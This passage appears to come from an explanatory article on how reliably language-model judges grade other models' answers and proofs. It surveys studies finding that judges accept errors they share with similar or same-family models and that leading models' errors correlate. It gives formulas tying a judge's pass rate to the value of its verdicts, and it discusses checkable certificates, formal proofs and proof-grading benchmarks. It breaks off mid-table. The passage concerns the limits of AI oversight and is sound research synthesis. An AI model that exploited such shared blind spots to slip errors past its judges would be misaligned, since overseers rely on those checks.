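With long reasoning, the judges also rejected more wrong answers as problems became easier, which the ordinary judges had not done. So on hard problems, a reasoning judge is likely to make more errors of both kinds, rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones. Its ability to solve the problem may therefore matter more for its verdicts than it did for the ordinary judges.

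The researchers also tested Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, but only on mathematics. The effects of difficulty and solver strength persisted. Both also persisted when Qwen2.5-72B received different instructions, including a prompt to solve the problem first and refer to its own solution.

These checks did not repeat the comparison between solving and judging, so nobody knows whether judges that reason at length also stop improving on hard problems. The solutions also came from the same 15 models as before, none of which reasoned at length, whereas developers today would normally have one reasoning model judge another's work.

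Newer models are better judges overall. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 18 models check whether long research reports and records of coding sessions met specific requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the coding sessions. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the judges in the older experiment, scored 52% and 62%. But the study did not measure whether the judges could do the tasks themselves, and checking a stated requirement is easier than deciding whether an answer is right with nothing to compare it to.

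### Judges miss the mistakes they would make themselves

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. Qwen3-32B is a strong solver, but it also comes from the same developer as the judge. Models trained on similar data in similar ways may make the same mistakes, and a judge that compares solutions with its own answer will accept a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

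The effect is clearest when a model judges itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Every judge was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after controlling for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were to judges in general.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks. When models judged their own solutions or those of models in the same family, better solvers had a higher false positive rate (FPR), meaning they accepted wrong solutions more often. When they judged models from other families, better solvers had a slightly lower FPR. So a better solver can be worse at catching errors in its own solutions or those of closely related models.

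Lu and colleagues found that judges also accepted more wrong answers from models in other families when those models' written solutions resembled the judge's own. This correlation could partly reflect the solver's strength, because strong models may resemble one another and their errors are harder for any judge to catch.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separated the two more carefully. Their similarity measure, $\kappa_p$, has the same form as the κ that Krumdick and colleagues used, but it compares how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions with how often they would if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two models each get half of a set of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 25% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on about 8%, for 33% agreement.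 If they actually agree on 60%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.4.

The researchers asked 39 models 8,707 questions, once as multiple choice and once without options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then graded the free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on multiple choice (51% against 41%).

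Across all pairs, the correlation between a judge's score for a model and the similarity between the two averaged 0.84. Much of that is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. The scores don't show whether judges accepted more of the similar models' wrong answers or rejected fewer of their right ones. Goel and colleagues also note that they can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

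*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model's own answers as the key for grading other models, drawing on the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. A judge therefore gave weaker models credit for errors they shared with it, especially if they came from the same company. It also marked stronger models down, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the judge's own answer was wrong.

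### Does a judge from another family do better?

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, better problem solvers made better judges. They measured a judge's usefulness by how much the solver's accuracy rose when they counted only the answers the judge accepted. Judges were least useful on their own answers, somewhat more useful on answers from other models in their family, and most useful on answers from other families. Training the Qwen models to reason made them less useful as judges of their own answers and more useful as judges of other families' answers.

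Reasoning models may gain little from judging their own solutions because they already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A Qwen3 model has usually already checked its solution once and missed the errors that remain, so a second check is unlikely to find them.

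More recent results make the choice of model family look less important. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same. If this continues, a strong judge from another developer will increasingly make the same mistakes as the student.

This seems to have already happened among the best models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The three judges were 91–93% accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as judges with unrelated errors would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges statistically equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. When three Gemini models were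 added, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42 on average) as between the Gemini models (0.40).

This experiment compared judges with one another, not with the models whose answers they judged, and it used preferences, while the other studies used correct answers. It suggests that strong models from different companies share blind spots, but it doesn't directly show that one would miss errors in another's solution.

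*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A Gemma model and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors overlapped more than those of any other pair of different models, including two Qwen models of different sizes.

Asking several judges to vote runs into the same difficulty. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so J stayed at 0.42. On graduate-level science questions, however, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, apparently because the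 judges' errors there were less alike.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more varied. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, even though the small models were much less accurate individually. But a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better, at 93.3%.

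## How does a pass rate limit what a verdict is worth?

A short calculation shows that if a judge grades only by solving the problem and comparing answers, its pass rate limits how informative its verdicts can be, and below a certain pass rate the verdicts mislead. Real judges don't always work this way, but GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contain solving mistakes, which suggests that judges often do something close to it.

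### The formulas

Suppose a problem has a single correct answer. The judge attempts it once, without seeing the student's work, and accepts the student's answer only if the two answers match. Let $p$ be the judge's pass rate on this problem, and let $c$ be the chance that the two answers match when both are wrong.

| Student's answer | Judge's own answer | Probability, given the student's answer | Verdict |
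|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | $p$ | Accept |
| Correct | Wrong | $1-p$ | Reject |
| Wrong | Correct | $p$ | Reject |
| Wrong | Wrong, same as the student's | $(1-p)c$ | Accept |
| Wrong | Wrong, different | $(1-p)(1-c)$ | Reject |

Reading off the rows that end in acceptance gives

$$\text{TPR} = p, \qquad \text{FPR} = (1-p)c, \qquad J = p - (1-p)c.$$

J can never exceed $p$, and it is positive only when

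$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

A judge that guesses at random among four options has $p = 1/4$. If the student guesses too, $c = 1/3$ and J is 0, as it should be for guesswork. If the judge and the student make the same mistake whenever both are wrong, $c = 1$, and the judge's verdicts help only if it solves the problem more than half the time.

The calculation assumes that the judge's attempt is independent of the student's answer. On a single problem, this holds if the judge solves it in a separate session, but not if the judge reads the student's solution first. It also fails if the calculation uses averages over many problems, because two models tend to succeed on the same easy ones.

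### Three judges

In this invented example, a student gets 20% of its answers to a problem right, and three judges grade them by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers.

| Judge | $p$ | $c$ | TPR | FPR | J | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 11% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 56% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 67% |

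Out of 100 answers, 20 are correct and 80 are wrong. Judge A accepts 4 of the correct ones and 32 of the wrong ones, so about 11% of the answers it accepts are correct. The answers it rejects are correct more often, at 16 out of 64 (25%). Judge B solves the problem no more often than A, but its wrong answers rarely match the student's, so it accepts the same 4 correct answers and only about 3 wrong ones.

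*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that a judge's acceptance multiplies an answer's odds of being correct by TPR/FPR. This is Bayes' theorem applied to a judge whose errors are independent of the student's. The student's odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Judge A's ratio of 0.5 halves them, and judge B's ratio of 5 raises them to 1.25. For a judge that solves the problem and compares answers, the ratio is $p/((1-p)c)$, so halving the rate of shared mistakes doubles the odds that an accepted answer is right.

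People often use a judge by sampling answers from a student until the judge accepts one. Lu and colleagues show that, with enough attempts, the student's accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. Filtering with judge A would therefore lower this student's accuracy from 20% to 11%, while filtering with B would raise it to 56%. Without an answer key, A might look better, because it accepts an answer after about three attempts on average, compared with about 14 for B.

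### How often do wrong answers coincide?

The pass rate a judge needs depends on $c$, and several studies have measured something close to $c$. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with thinking mode on and off, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. This is the $c$ that applies when a model grades its own work. The table covers four of the five question sets, and its last column is calculated from the formula.

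| Questions | Chance that two wrong answers agree | Pass rate needed for a positive J |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (whole-number answers) | 0.10–0.26 | 9–21% |
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 0.30–0.51 | 23–34% |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.61–0.77 | 38–44% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.59–0.77 | 37–44% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with thinking on than with it off. Thinking also raises the pass rate, so it usually makes a judge better overall. But on a problem that the model never solves even with thinking on, J equals $-c$, so its verdicts get worse when its wrong answers match more often.

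Different models agree less. Kim and colleagues also compared 349 models on a second set of questions, most of them with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against about 13% for random choices. At that rate, a judge needs a pass rate of about 30%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that held for a particular judge and student, the judge would need a pass rate of nearly 50%.

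Faulty answer keys inflate some of these figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the MMLU-Pro questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Near-universal agreement on a "wrong" answer may therefore be a reason to check the key.

Because $c$ depends on both the judge and the student, one judge can have different error rates for different students. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single judge giving pass-or-fail grades ranks models correctly if it does better than random and its error rates are the same for every model it grades. Solve-and-compare judging easily breaks the second condition. Suppose a judge with a pass rate of 0.5 grades a close relative that is right 40% of the time ($c = 0.7$)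 and an unrelated model that is right 50% of the time ($c = 0.2$). The judge accepts 41% of the relative's answers and 30% of the unrelated model's, so it ranks the less accurate model higher.

### What an average hides

Suppose the two teachers contrasted earlier both have an average pass rate of 50%, and $c$ is 0.5 throughout. One always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while the other solves each problem half the time.

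| Teacher | Problems | $p$ | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or never | First half | 1 | 1 |
| Always or never | Second half | 0 | −0.5 |
| Half the time | All | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The mean J is 0.25 for both teachers because J rises linearly with $p$ when $c$ is fixed, so the mean depends only on the average pass rate. But on the second half of the problems, every answer the always-or-never teacher accepts is wrong, while the half-the-time teacher gives mildly useful verdicts on all the problems.

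Pooling all the answers, as in the earlier examples, can make the always-or-never teacher look even better. If the student is right 60% of the time on the first half and 20% on the second, that teacher has a pooled TPR of 0.75 and a pooled FPR of 0.33, so its pooled J is 0.42. The other teacher's J stays at 0.25.

This may explain the odd AIME result from White and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo graded answers well on problems it seldom solved. A solve-and-compare judge could not do that on a single problem, but its pooled TPR would be close to 1 if GPT-4 Turbo and the model it graded solved the same few easy problems. Their wrong answers would also seldom match, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. This explanation is only plausible, since the data contain so few correct answers.

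Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, where they used a few human labels and many judge verdicts to estimate how often a model fails. They argue that a single TPR and FPR for a whole set mix together cases of different difficulty. When they grouped answers by the judge's confidence and estimated the rates separately for each group, the mean squared error of their estimates was up to roughly 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative.

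### Voting over the judge's own attempts

A judge can also solve the problem several times and use its most common answer as the reference. In the formulas, $p$ is then the chance that the vote picks the correct answer, and $c$ is the chance that a wrong winning answer matches the student's wrong answer. With enough attempts, the vote almost always picks the answer the judge is most likely to give. J approaches 1 on problems where that answer is correct, but on the rest TPR falls to 0 and J is zero or negative.

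Voting over a judge's repeated attempts selects the most common answer, even if that answer has no majority. If a judge is right in 40% of attempts, voting will select the correct answer when the wrong answers are scattered, but not when 45% of attempts give the same wrong answer.

If the half-the-time teacher's wrong attempts, like the student's, are split evenly between two wrong answers, voting raises its J from 0.25 with one attempt to about 0.43 with five and 0.56 with nine. Voting doesn't help the always-or-never teacher, because none of its attempts are correct on the problems it fails.

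A judge that grades by solving the problem and comparing answers does better to pool its answers before grading than to pool its grades. With enough attempts, the most common answer from the judge that is right 40% of the time and scatters its other answers will be the correct one, and the judge will accept students who give it. If the judge instead grades the student on each attempt and takes the majority verdict, 60% of its verdicts on a correct answer will be rejections, so with enough attempts it will reject every correct answer. It will also reject the wrong ones, so J falls to 0.

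When problems have only two possible answers, the effect of majority voting on accuracy across a whole set is known exactly. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, shows that sets with the same initial accuracy can improve, get worse or change direction as the number of votes grows. In one example, the success rate is 80% on three fifths of the problems and 30% on the rest. Average accuracy rises from 60% with one vote to 63% with five, then returns toward 60% as more votes are added. Accuracy on the harder problems falls from 30% to 16% by the fifth vote and keeps falling. Liu also cites a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo, judging between two answers, became slightly less accurate as it cast more votes.

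*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting on solving, which for a comparing judge is the same as its effect on TPR. Two small models answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but its accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions. The averages still rose because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

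Using agreement among attempts to decide when to vote made little difference, with results within 0.2 points of voting on everything. Even on the questions where Qwen's attempts agreed most, the most common answer was right only about half the time, and for Llama it was right 29% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why agreement is such a weak sign of correctness. When GPT-4.1's vote on these science questions was wrong, a steady preference for particular wrong options could account for 81–93% of the agreement among its attempts. Drawing more attempts from the same model just brings out the same preference.

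These problems should be rarer for reasoning models. Althoubi found that, on average, models got fewer than half of their attempts right on 37% of problems with thinking off and 14% with it on. But the wrong answers on the remaining problems agreed with each other more, which makes the vote harder to correct there. Weighting votes by confidence did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and question set.

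### How well do the formulas fit real judges?

Zhou and colleagues' calculation for three-option questions is a special case of the formulas, with $p = 0$ and $c = 0.5$. They mistakenly attribute the judge's correct rejections to cases where it picks the same wrong answer as the student, but a matching answer leads to acceptance. The mistake doesn't change their number, because the judge's answer is equally likely to match the student's or differ from it here.

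Zhou and colleagues argue that the effect disappears when there are many possible answers. In their ten-option questions, judges did not fall below chance, and if wrong choices were spread evenly, $c$ would be only 0.11. Measurements by Kim and colleagues and by Althoubi suggest that extra options help less than their number implies, because models tend to pick the same few wrong ones.

On harder problems, where $p$ is lower, the formulas predict a lower TPR, and Zhou and colleagues found this. The formulas also predict a higher FPR unless $c$ falls at the same time. The two reasoning judges showed this trend in FPR, but the ordinary judges did not.

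The levels fit less well, because real judges accept too many solutions. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong mathematics solutions. A judge that solves each problem separately and compares answers has an FPR of at most $1-p$. If Qwen2.5-72B judged this way, it would have to fail at least 83% of its own attempts at those problems, which seems too many for a model that solved about 40% of the hard problems. On problems of medium difficulty, Qwen3-32B had a pass rate of about 0.8 and a J of about 0.5. Comparing answers would have given it a J of at least 0.6, even if all its wrong answers had matched the student's.

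A small change to the model can account for this. Suppose that with probability $h$ the judge simply goes along with the solution in front of it, and otherwise solves and compares as before. Then

$$\text{TPR} = h + (1-h)p, \qquad \text{FPR} = h + (1-h)(1-p)c, \qquad J = (1-h)\,[\,p - (1-p)c\,].$$

Going along with the student raises both acceptance rates and moves J towards 0, whether J is positive or negative. With $p = 0.8$ and $c = 0.5$, an $h$ of about 0.3 reduces J from 0.7 to 0.5. A higher $h$ for well-organised solutions would explain why judges miss more of the errors that strong solvers make. It would also explain why some judges are nearly uninformative on problems they can't solve, although the original formulas predict they would be misleading. This is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured $h$, and other changes to the model might fit the same data.

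### Judges that do more than compare

These limits don't apply to a judge that has other evidence about the answer, such as a false step in the student's reasoning or the result of running the student's program on test inputs. Some answers come with a certificate, which is extra information that makes them easy to check. For example, someone who claims that a large number isn't prime can supply two factors, and a judge with a calculator only has to multiply them. The judge then has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, even if it could never have found the factors itself.

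The formulas also apply only when there is a single correct answer that the judge can recognise. Two correct proofs or programs can look very different, so a judge that compared them directly would reject good work. Even when the answer is short, a judge that doesn't notice that two expressions are equal will have a TPR below $p$.

Some evidence suggests that inspecting reasoning is easier than producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve very difficult, open-ended mathematics problems and then check their own solutions step by step. On nearly all problems, according to human annotators, the models judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had written correctly. But this comparison uses raw accuracy, so it doesn't show on its own that the models could tell good steps from bad ones.

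## When can a model check a solution it could not have found?

A model can check a solution it could not have found if the solution comes with evidence that the model can test without solving the problem. Such evidence is always available for some problems, while for others nobody knows how to supply it. Arguments written in ordinary language, which make up much of what teachers grade, fall somewhere in between, and the results for them are mixed.

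### Answers that are quick to check

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei calls it *asymmetry of verification* when a task is much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Writing the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team years, but anyone can check whether the site works by using it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as computing it, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

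Factorisation is the textbook example of a problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Factorising 8,051 by trial division means trying 23 primes, from 2 up to 83, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. For numbers of the size used in internet encryption, finding the factors is practically impossible but checking them still takes a split second, as the mathematician John D. Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). Cook also mentions differential equations. The methods for solving them can look like guesswork, but anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation.

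Checking that an answer is the best possible takes more than the answer itself. Suppose a workshop earns $3 on a chair and $2 on a stool. A chair takes one hour and two planks, a stool takes one hour and one plank, and the workshop has four hours and six planks. Someone proposes two chairs and two stools, for a profit of $10. With $x$ chairs and $y$ stools, the profit is $3x + 2y$ and the limits are $x + y \leq 4$ and $2x + y \leq 6$. Adding the limits gives $3x + 2y \leq 10$, so no plan can earn more than $10.

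That addition is a certificate of optimality. Every problem of this type (a linear program) that has a best solution also has such a certificate, and checking one takes only multiplication and addition, however long the search took. For a route through a hundred cities, by contrast, a judge can easily add up the length, but nobody knows a general way to show briefly that no shorter route exists.

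Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, a grader can check a competition problem by comparing answers, and with a test suite, a reviewer can check a program by running the tests. Tests are weaker evidence than factors, though. A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a program that passes may still fail on an untested input, as Iyengar found with many of GPT-4o's programs.

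### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. Such a map can be undone near a point exactly when its Jacobian determinant, computed from the map's derivatives, is non-zero there. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

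The counterexample takes three numbers to three numbers:

$$F(z_1,z_2,z_3)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+z_1z_2)^3z_3+z_2^2(1+z_1z_2)(4+3z_1z_2)\\ z_2+3z_1(1+z_1z_2)^2z_3+3z_1z_2^2(4+3z_1z_2)\\ 2z_1-3z_1^2z_2-z_1^3z_3\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse, because it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient school student could check the arithmetic. For the second point, $z_1z_2 = -3/2$, so the first coordinate of its image is $(-1/2)^3 \cdot 13/2 + 9/4 \cdot (-1/2) \cdot (-1/2) = -13/16 + 9/16 = -1/4$.

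In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" and says the map was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have had degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, but each of the map's three components has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

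The check is easy because the conjecture is a claim about all polynomial maps, so a single exception refutes it. The exception fits in three lines, and any computer algebra system can verify both of its required properties exactly. If the conjecture had been true, a judge would have had to follow a proof covering infinitely many maps. The two-dimensional version is still open.

Checking the map doesn't require understanding why it works. Tao rebuilt the example from simpler geometric ideas but still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step of the construction. A model can confirm the map with full confidence even if it would never have found it.

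### Formal proofs

Most results can't be checked with three lines of algebra, but a *formal proof* can make any proof easy to check. It is written in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) did this for Alpöge's map in Isabelle. Their entry has the same date as the announcement, and other people posted Lean versions that day.

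*FormalProofBench* (2026) grades proofs with the Lean kernel because a written proof may leave out a critical case or rely on a lemma that doesn't exist, and even expert reviewers can overlook such errors. Each task pairs an advanced undergraduate or graduate-level problem in ordinary language with a formal statement of it, and the model has to produce a proof that the kernel accepts.

A weak model with access to a proof assistant's kernel can give a reliable verdict on a formal proof far beyond its abilities, because the kernel checks the proof. The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. The model or a person has to judge that, although reading a statement is usually much easier than proving it. The larger limitation is that formal proofs take considerable extra work to write, and questions in law, history or medicine rarely have a formal statement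 at all.

### Recognising a solution the judge rarely finds

A written solution without a formal proof can still serve as a partial certificate, because following a step may be easier than thinking of it. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found a striking case with Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models. They took a problem from the 2024 AIME competition. It asks how many triples of non-negative integers $(a, b, c)$ satisfy

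$$a+b+c=300 \quad\text{and}\quad a^2b+a^2c+b^2a+b^2c+c^2a+c^2b=6{,}000{,}000.$$

Of 200 attempts, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The model then judged its own solutions repeatedly. Its averaged verdicts were 0.98 for the correct solution and 0.36 for the solutions that answered 1. If it had judged by attempting the problem once and comparing answers, it would have accepted 601 about one time in 200, so it was clearly judging some other way.

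One possibility comes from the mathematics. Given the first condition, the second is equivalent to $(100-a)(100-b)(100-c)=0$, which is hard to spot but easy to confirm by multiplying out. At least one of the three numbers must then be 100, which leaves 601 triples. Someone who finds only (100, 100, 100) will answer 1.

Across the exam's 15 problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved one with a single attempt, four when the researchers took the most common of 200 answers, and eight when they took the answer the model scored highest in its own checks. Choosing by score can find a correct answer even when a wrong one is more common, which voting cannot do.

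However, Zhao and colleagues describe leading models as remarkably weak at checking solutions without special prompting. They got better results by having the model rewrite solutions as a formal-looking sequence of lemmas and proofs, and by showing it competing solutions side by side, since a disagreement between two solutions points to where an error may be. Even then, 11 solutions to the triples problem that gave the wrong answer 6 scored 0.76, and the method worked only because a correct solution happened to score higher.

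### Questions with no short check

Some questions have answers that nobody can check quickly, even with a full written justification. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will. Answers to many everyday questions are hard to check because the evidence lies outside them. Checking a historical claim, for example, requires sources, however persuasive the answer is.

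In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models as judges on questions that had no known answer. They collected 500 Stack Exchange questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years, most of them scientific or technical, but some on subjects such as history and science fiction. Language models wrote answers, and other calls to language models, known as validators, judged them. A validator guessed what question the answer was responding to and compared it with the real one, then looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally judged whether the answer was correct. An answer had to pass repeated checks at every stage.

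For 144 of the 500 questions, at least one model's answer passed. By September 22, 2025, experts and some of the people who had asked the questions had examined answers to 91 of those questions and found a correct answer to 10. The paper's figures for individual models, which count answers rather than questions, add up to 11 correct out of 106 examined.

The success rate of about one in nine is probably too low. Reviewers find it easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so the examined questions lean towards failures. Even if the answers to all 53 unexamined questions were correct, the validators would have been right on 63 of the 144 questions, or 44%. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validators had no way to check without web search.

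Nie and colleagues first tested the validators on questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard, expert-written questions. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% correctly and judged answers with 65% accuracy, which they took as evidence that judging is easier than answering. But raw accuracy is misleading here because only about 13% of the answers in their main comparison of validators were correct. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right 87% of the time, and none of their validators reached that figure.

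Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, another name for the TPR, are better measures. The most precise validator, a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 that had to agree, had a precision of 40% and a recall of 25%. This implies an FPR of about 6% and a J of about 0.19, so its verdicts were somewhat informative. Asking o3 directly whether an answer was correct gave a higher J, about 0.34, but a precision of only 21%, because it accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

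A judge with a positive J can still be wrong about most of the answers it accepts if correct answers are rare enough. The most precise validator was about 4.5 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. That ratio gives the measured precision of 40% when 13% of answers are correct. If only 2% of the answers to unsolved questions were correct, the same ratio would give a precision of about 8%.

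### Checking the reasoning one step at a time

A judge that can't check a whole solution may be able to check parts of it. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on olympiad-level inequality problems. The tasks include finding the largest constant for which an inequality always holds and deciding which of two expressions is larger. Both have a short answer that a program or a simple judge can compare with a key, but a solver can reach the right answer by invalid reasoning.

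Their system uses one judge for the final answer and four for common flaws in the reasoning:

- claiming that an inequality always holds because it holds in a few examples,
- skipping a step that needs justification,
- replacing an exact value with a rounded one, such as 1.414 for √2,
- and making a mistake in arithmetic, which this judge looks for by turning the calculations into Python code and running it.

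The researchers compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions. A single judge that received all the criteria at once agreed poorly with the human labels. The specialised judges had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.93 out of 1. That average includes a perfect score for the judge that compared final answers with the key, while the four reasoning judges scored between 0.80 and 0.96.

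Narrow questions probably work better because they need less mathematical ability. A judge that cannot prove the inequality can still recognise that a solution generalises from three examples. But the system detects only the kinds of flaw it checks for. The designers chose the four categories after studying common mistakes, and a solution that misapplies an advanced theorem might pass all of them.

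Even so, the judges found flawed reasoning in many solutions that had correct final answers. OpenAI's o1 gave the correct answer to 62.5% of the 200 test problems, but only 8% of its solutions also passed the four reasoning judges.

Missing steps are especially hard to catch. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, took worked solutions to school-level word problems and either deleted a required calculation or inserted an invented fact. Four open-weight models with 2 to 26 billion parameters judged whether the answer followed. They passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest model passed 95% of these but flagged 29% of the solutions with an invented fact. A judge can see an out-of-place claim on the page, but it has to reconstruct the derivation to spot a gap, which is closer to solving the problem.

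These pass rates overstate the problem somewhat. Madiraju points out that the judges were asked whether the answer followed, not whether the solution showed every step, and a reader can often infer a missing calculation from the rest, so accepting such a solution is defensible. One of the models also called almost everything valid (148 of 150 items in one condition), which is weak evidence about missing steps in particular. The experiment had no solutions with plain arithmetic errors for comparison, and all four models were small.

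### Grading whole proofs

In olympiad and research mathematics, the task is often to prove a statement, so there is no final answer for a judge to compare with its own. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted subtle errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This gave them 48 solutions, which two experts graded from 0 to 7. The experts' agreement was 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

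Given a reference solution and a marking scheme, the models stayed below 0.70, a threshold that some educators use for automated scoring. Without these aids, the best model reached 0.53. References thus help with proofs too, but less than in the earlier experiments with final answers, and GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B graded better without them. A valid proof can take a different route from the reference, and the judge still has to find any error in the student's version. With both aids, three of the four models that the researchers examined most closely gave solutions one to two points too many on average.

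Stronger solvers are only modestly better than weaker ones at checking solutions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open-weight models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading models at judging competition proofs, though up to about 25% less consistent. With a set of prompts aimed at their specific weaknesses, Qwen3.5-35B performed on par with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap judges matched leading models on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1–10% of the cost. It also found that accepting a proof only when all verdicts agree raises precision, while a majority vote raises recall.

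### Do models grade proofs better than they write them?

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 11 models as provers and as judges. Part of the experiment used 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, with 91 model-written proofs that experts had marked valid or invalid. The table shows six of the models. J is calculated from the two middle columns.

| Model | Problems it proved | Valid proofs it accepted | Invalid proofs it rejected | J |
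|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 62% | 53% | 64% | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% | 0.44 |
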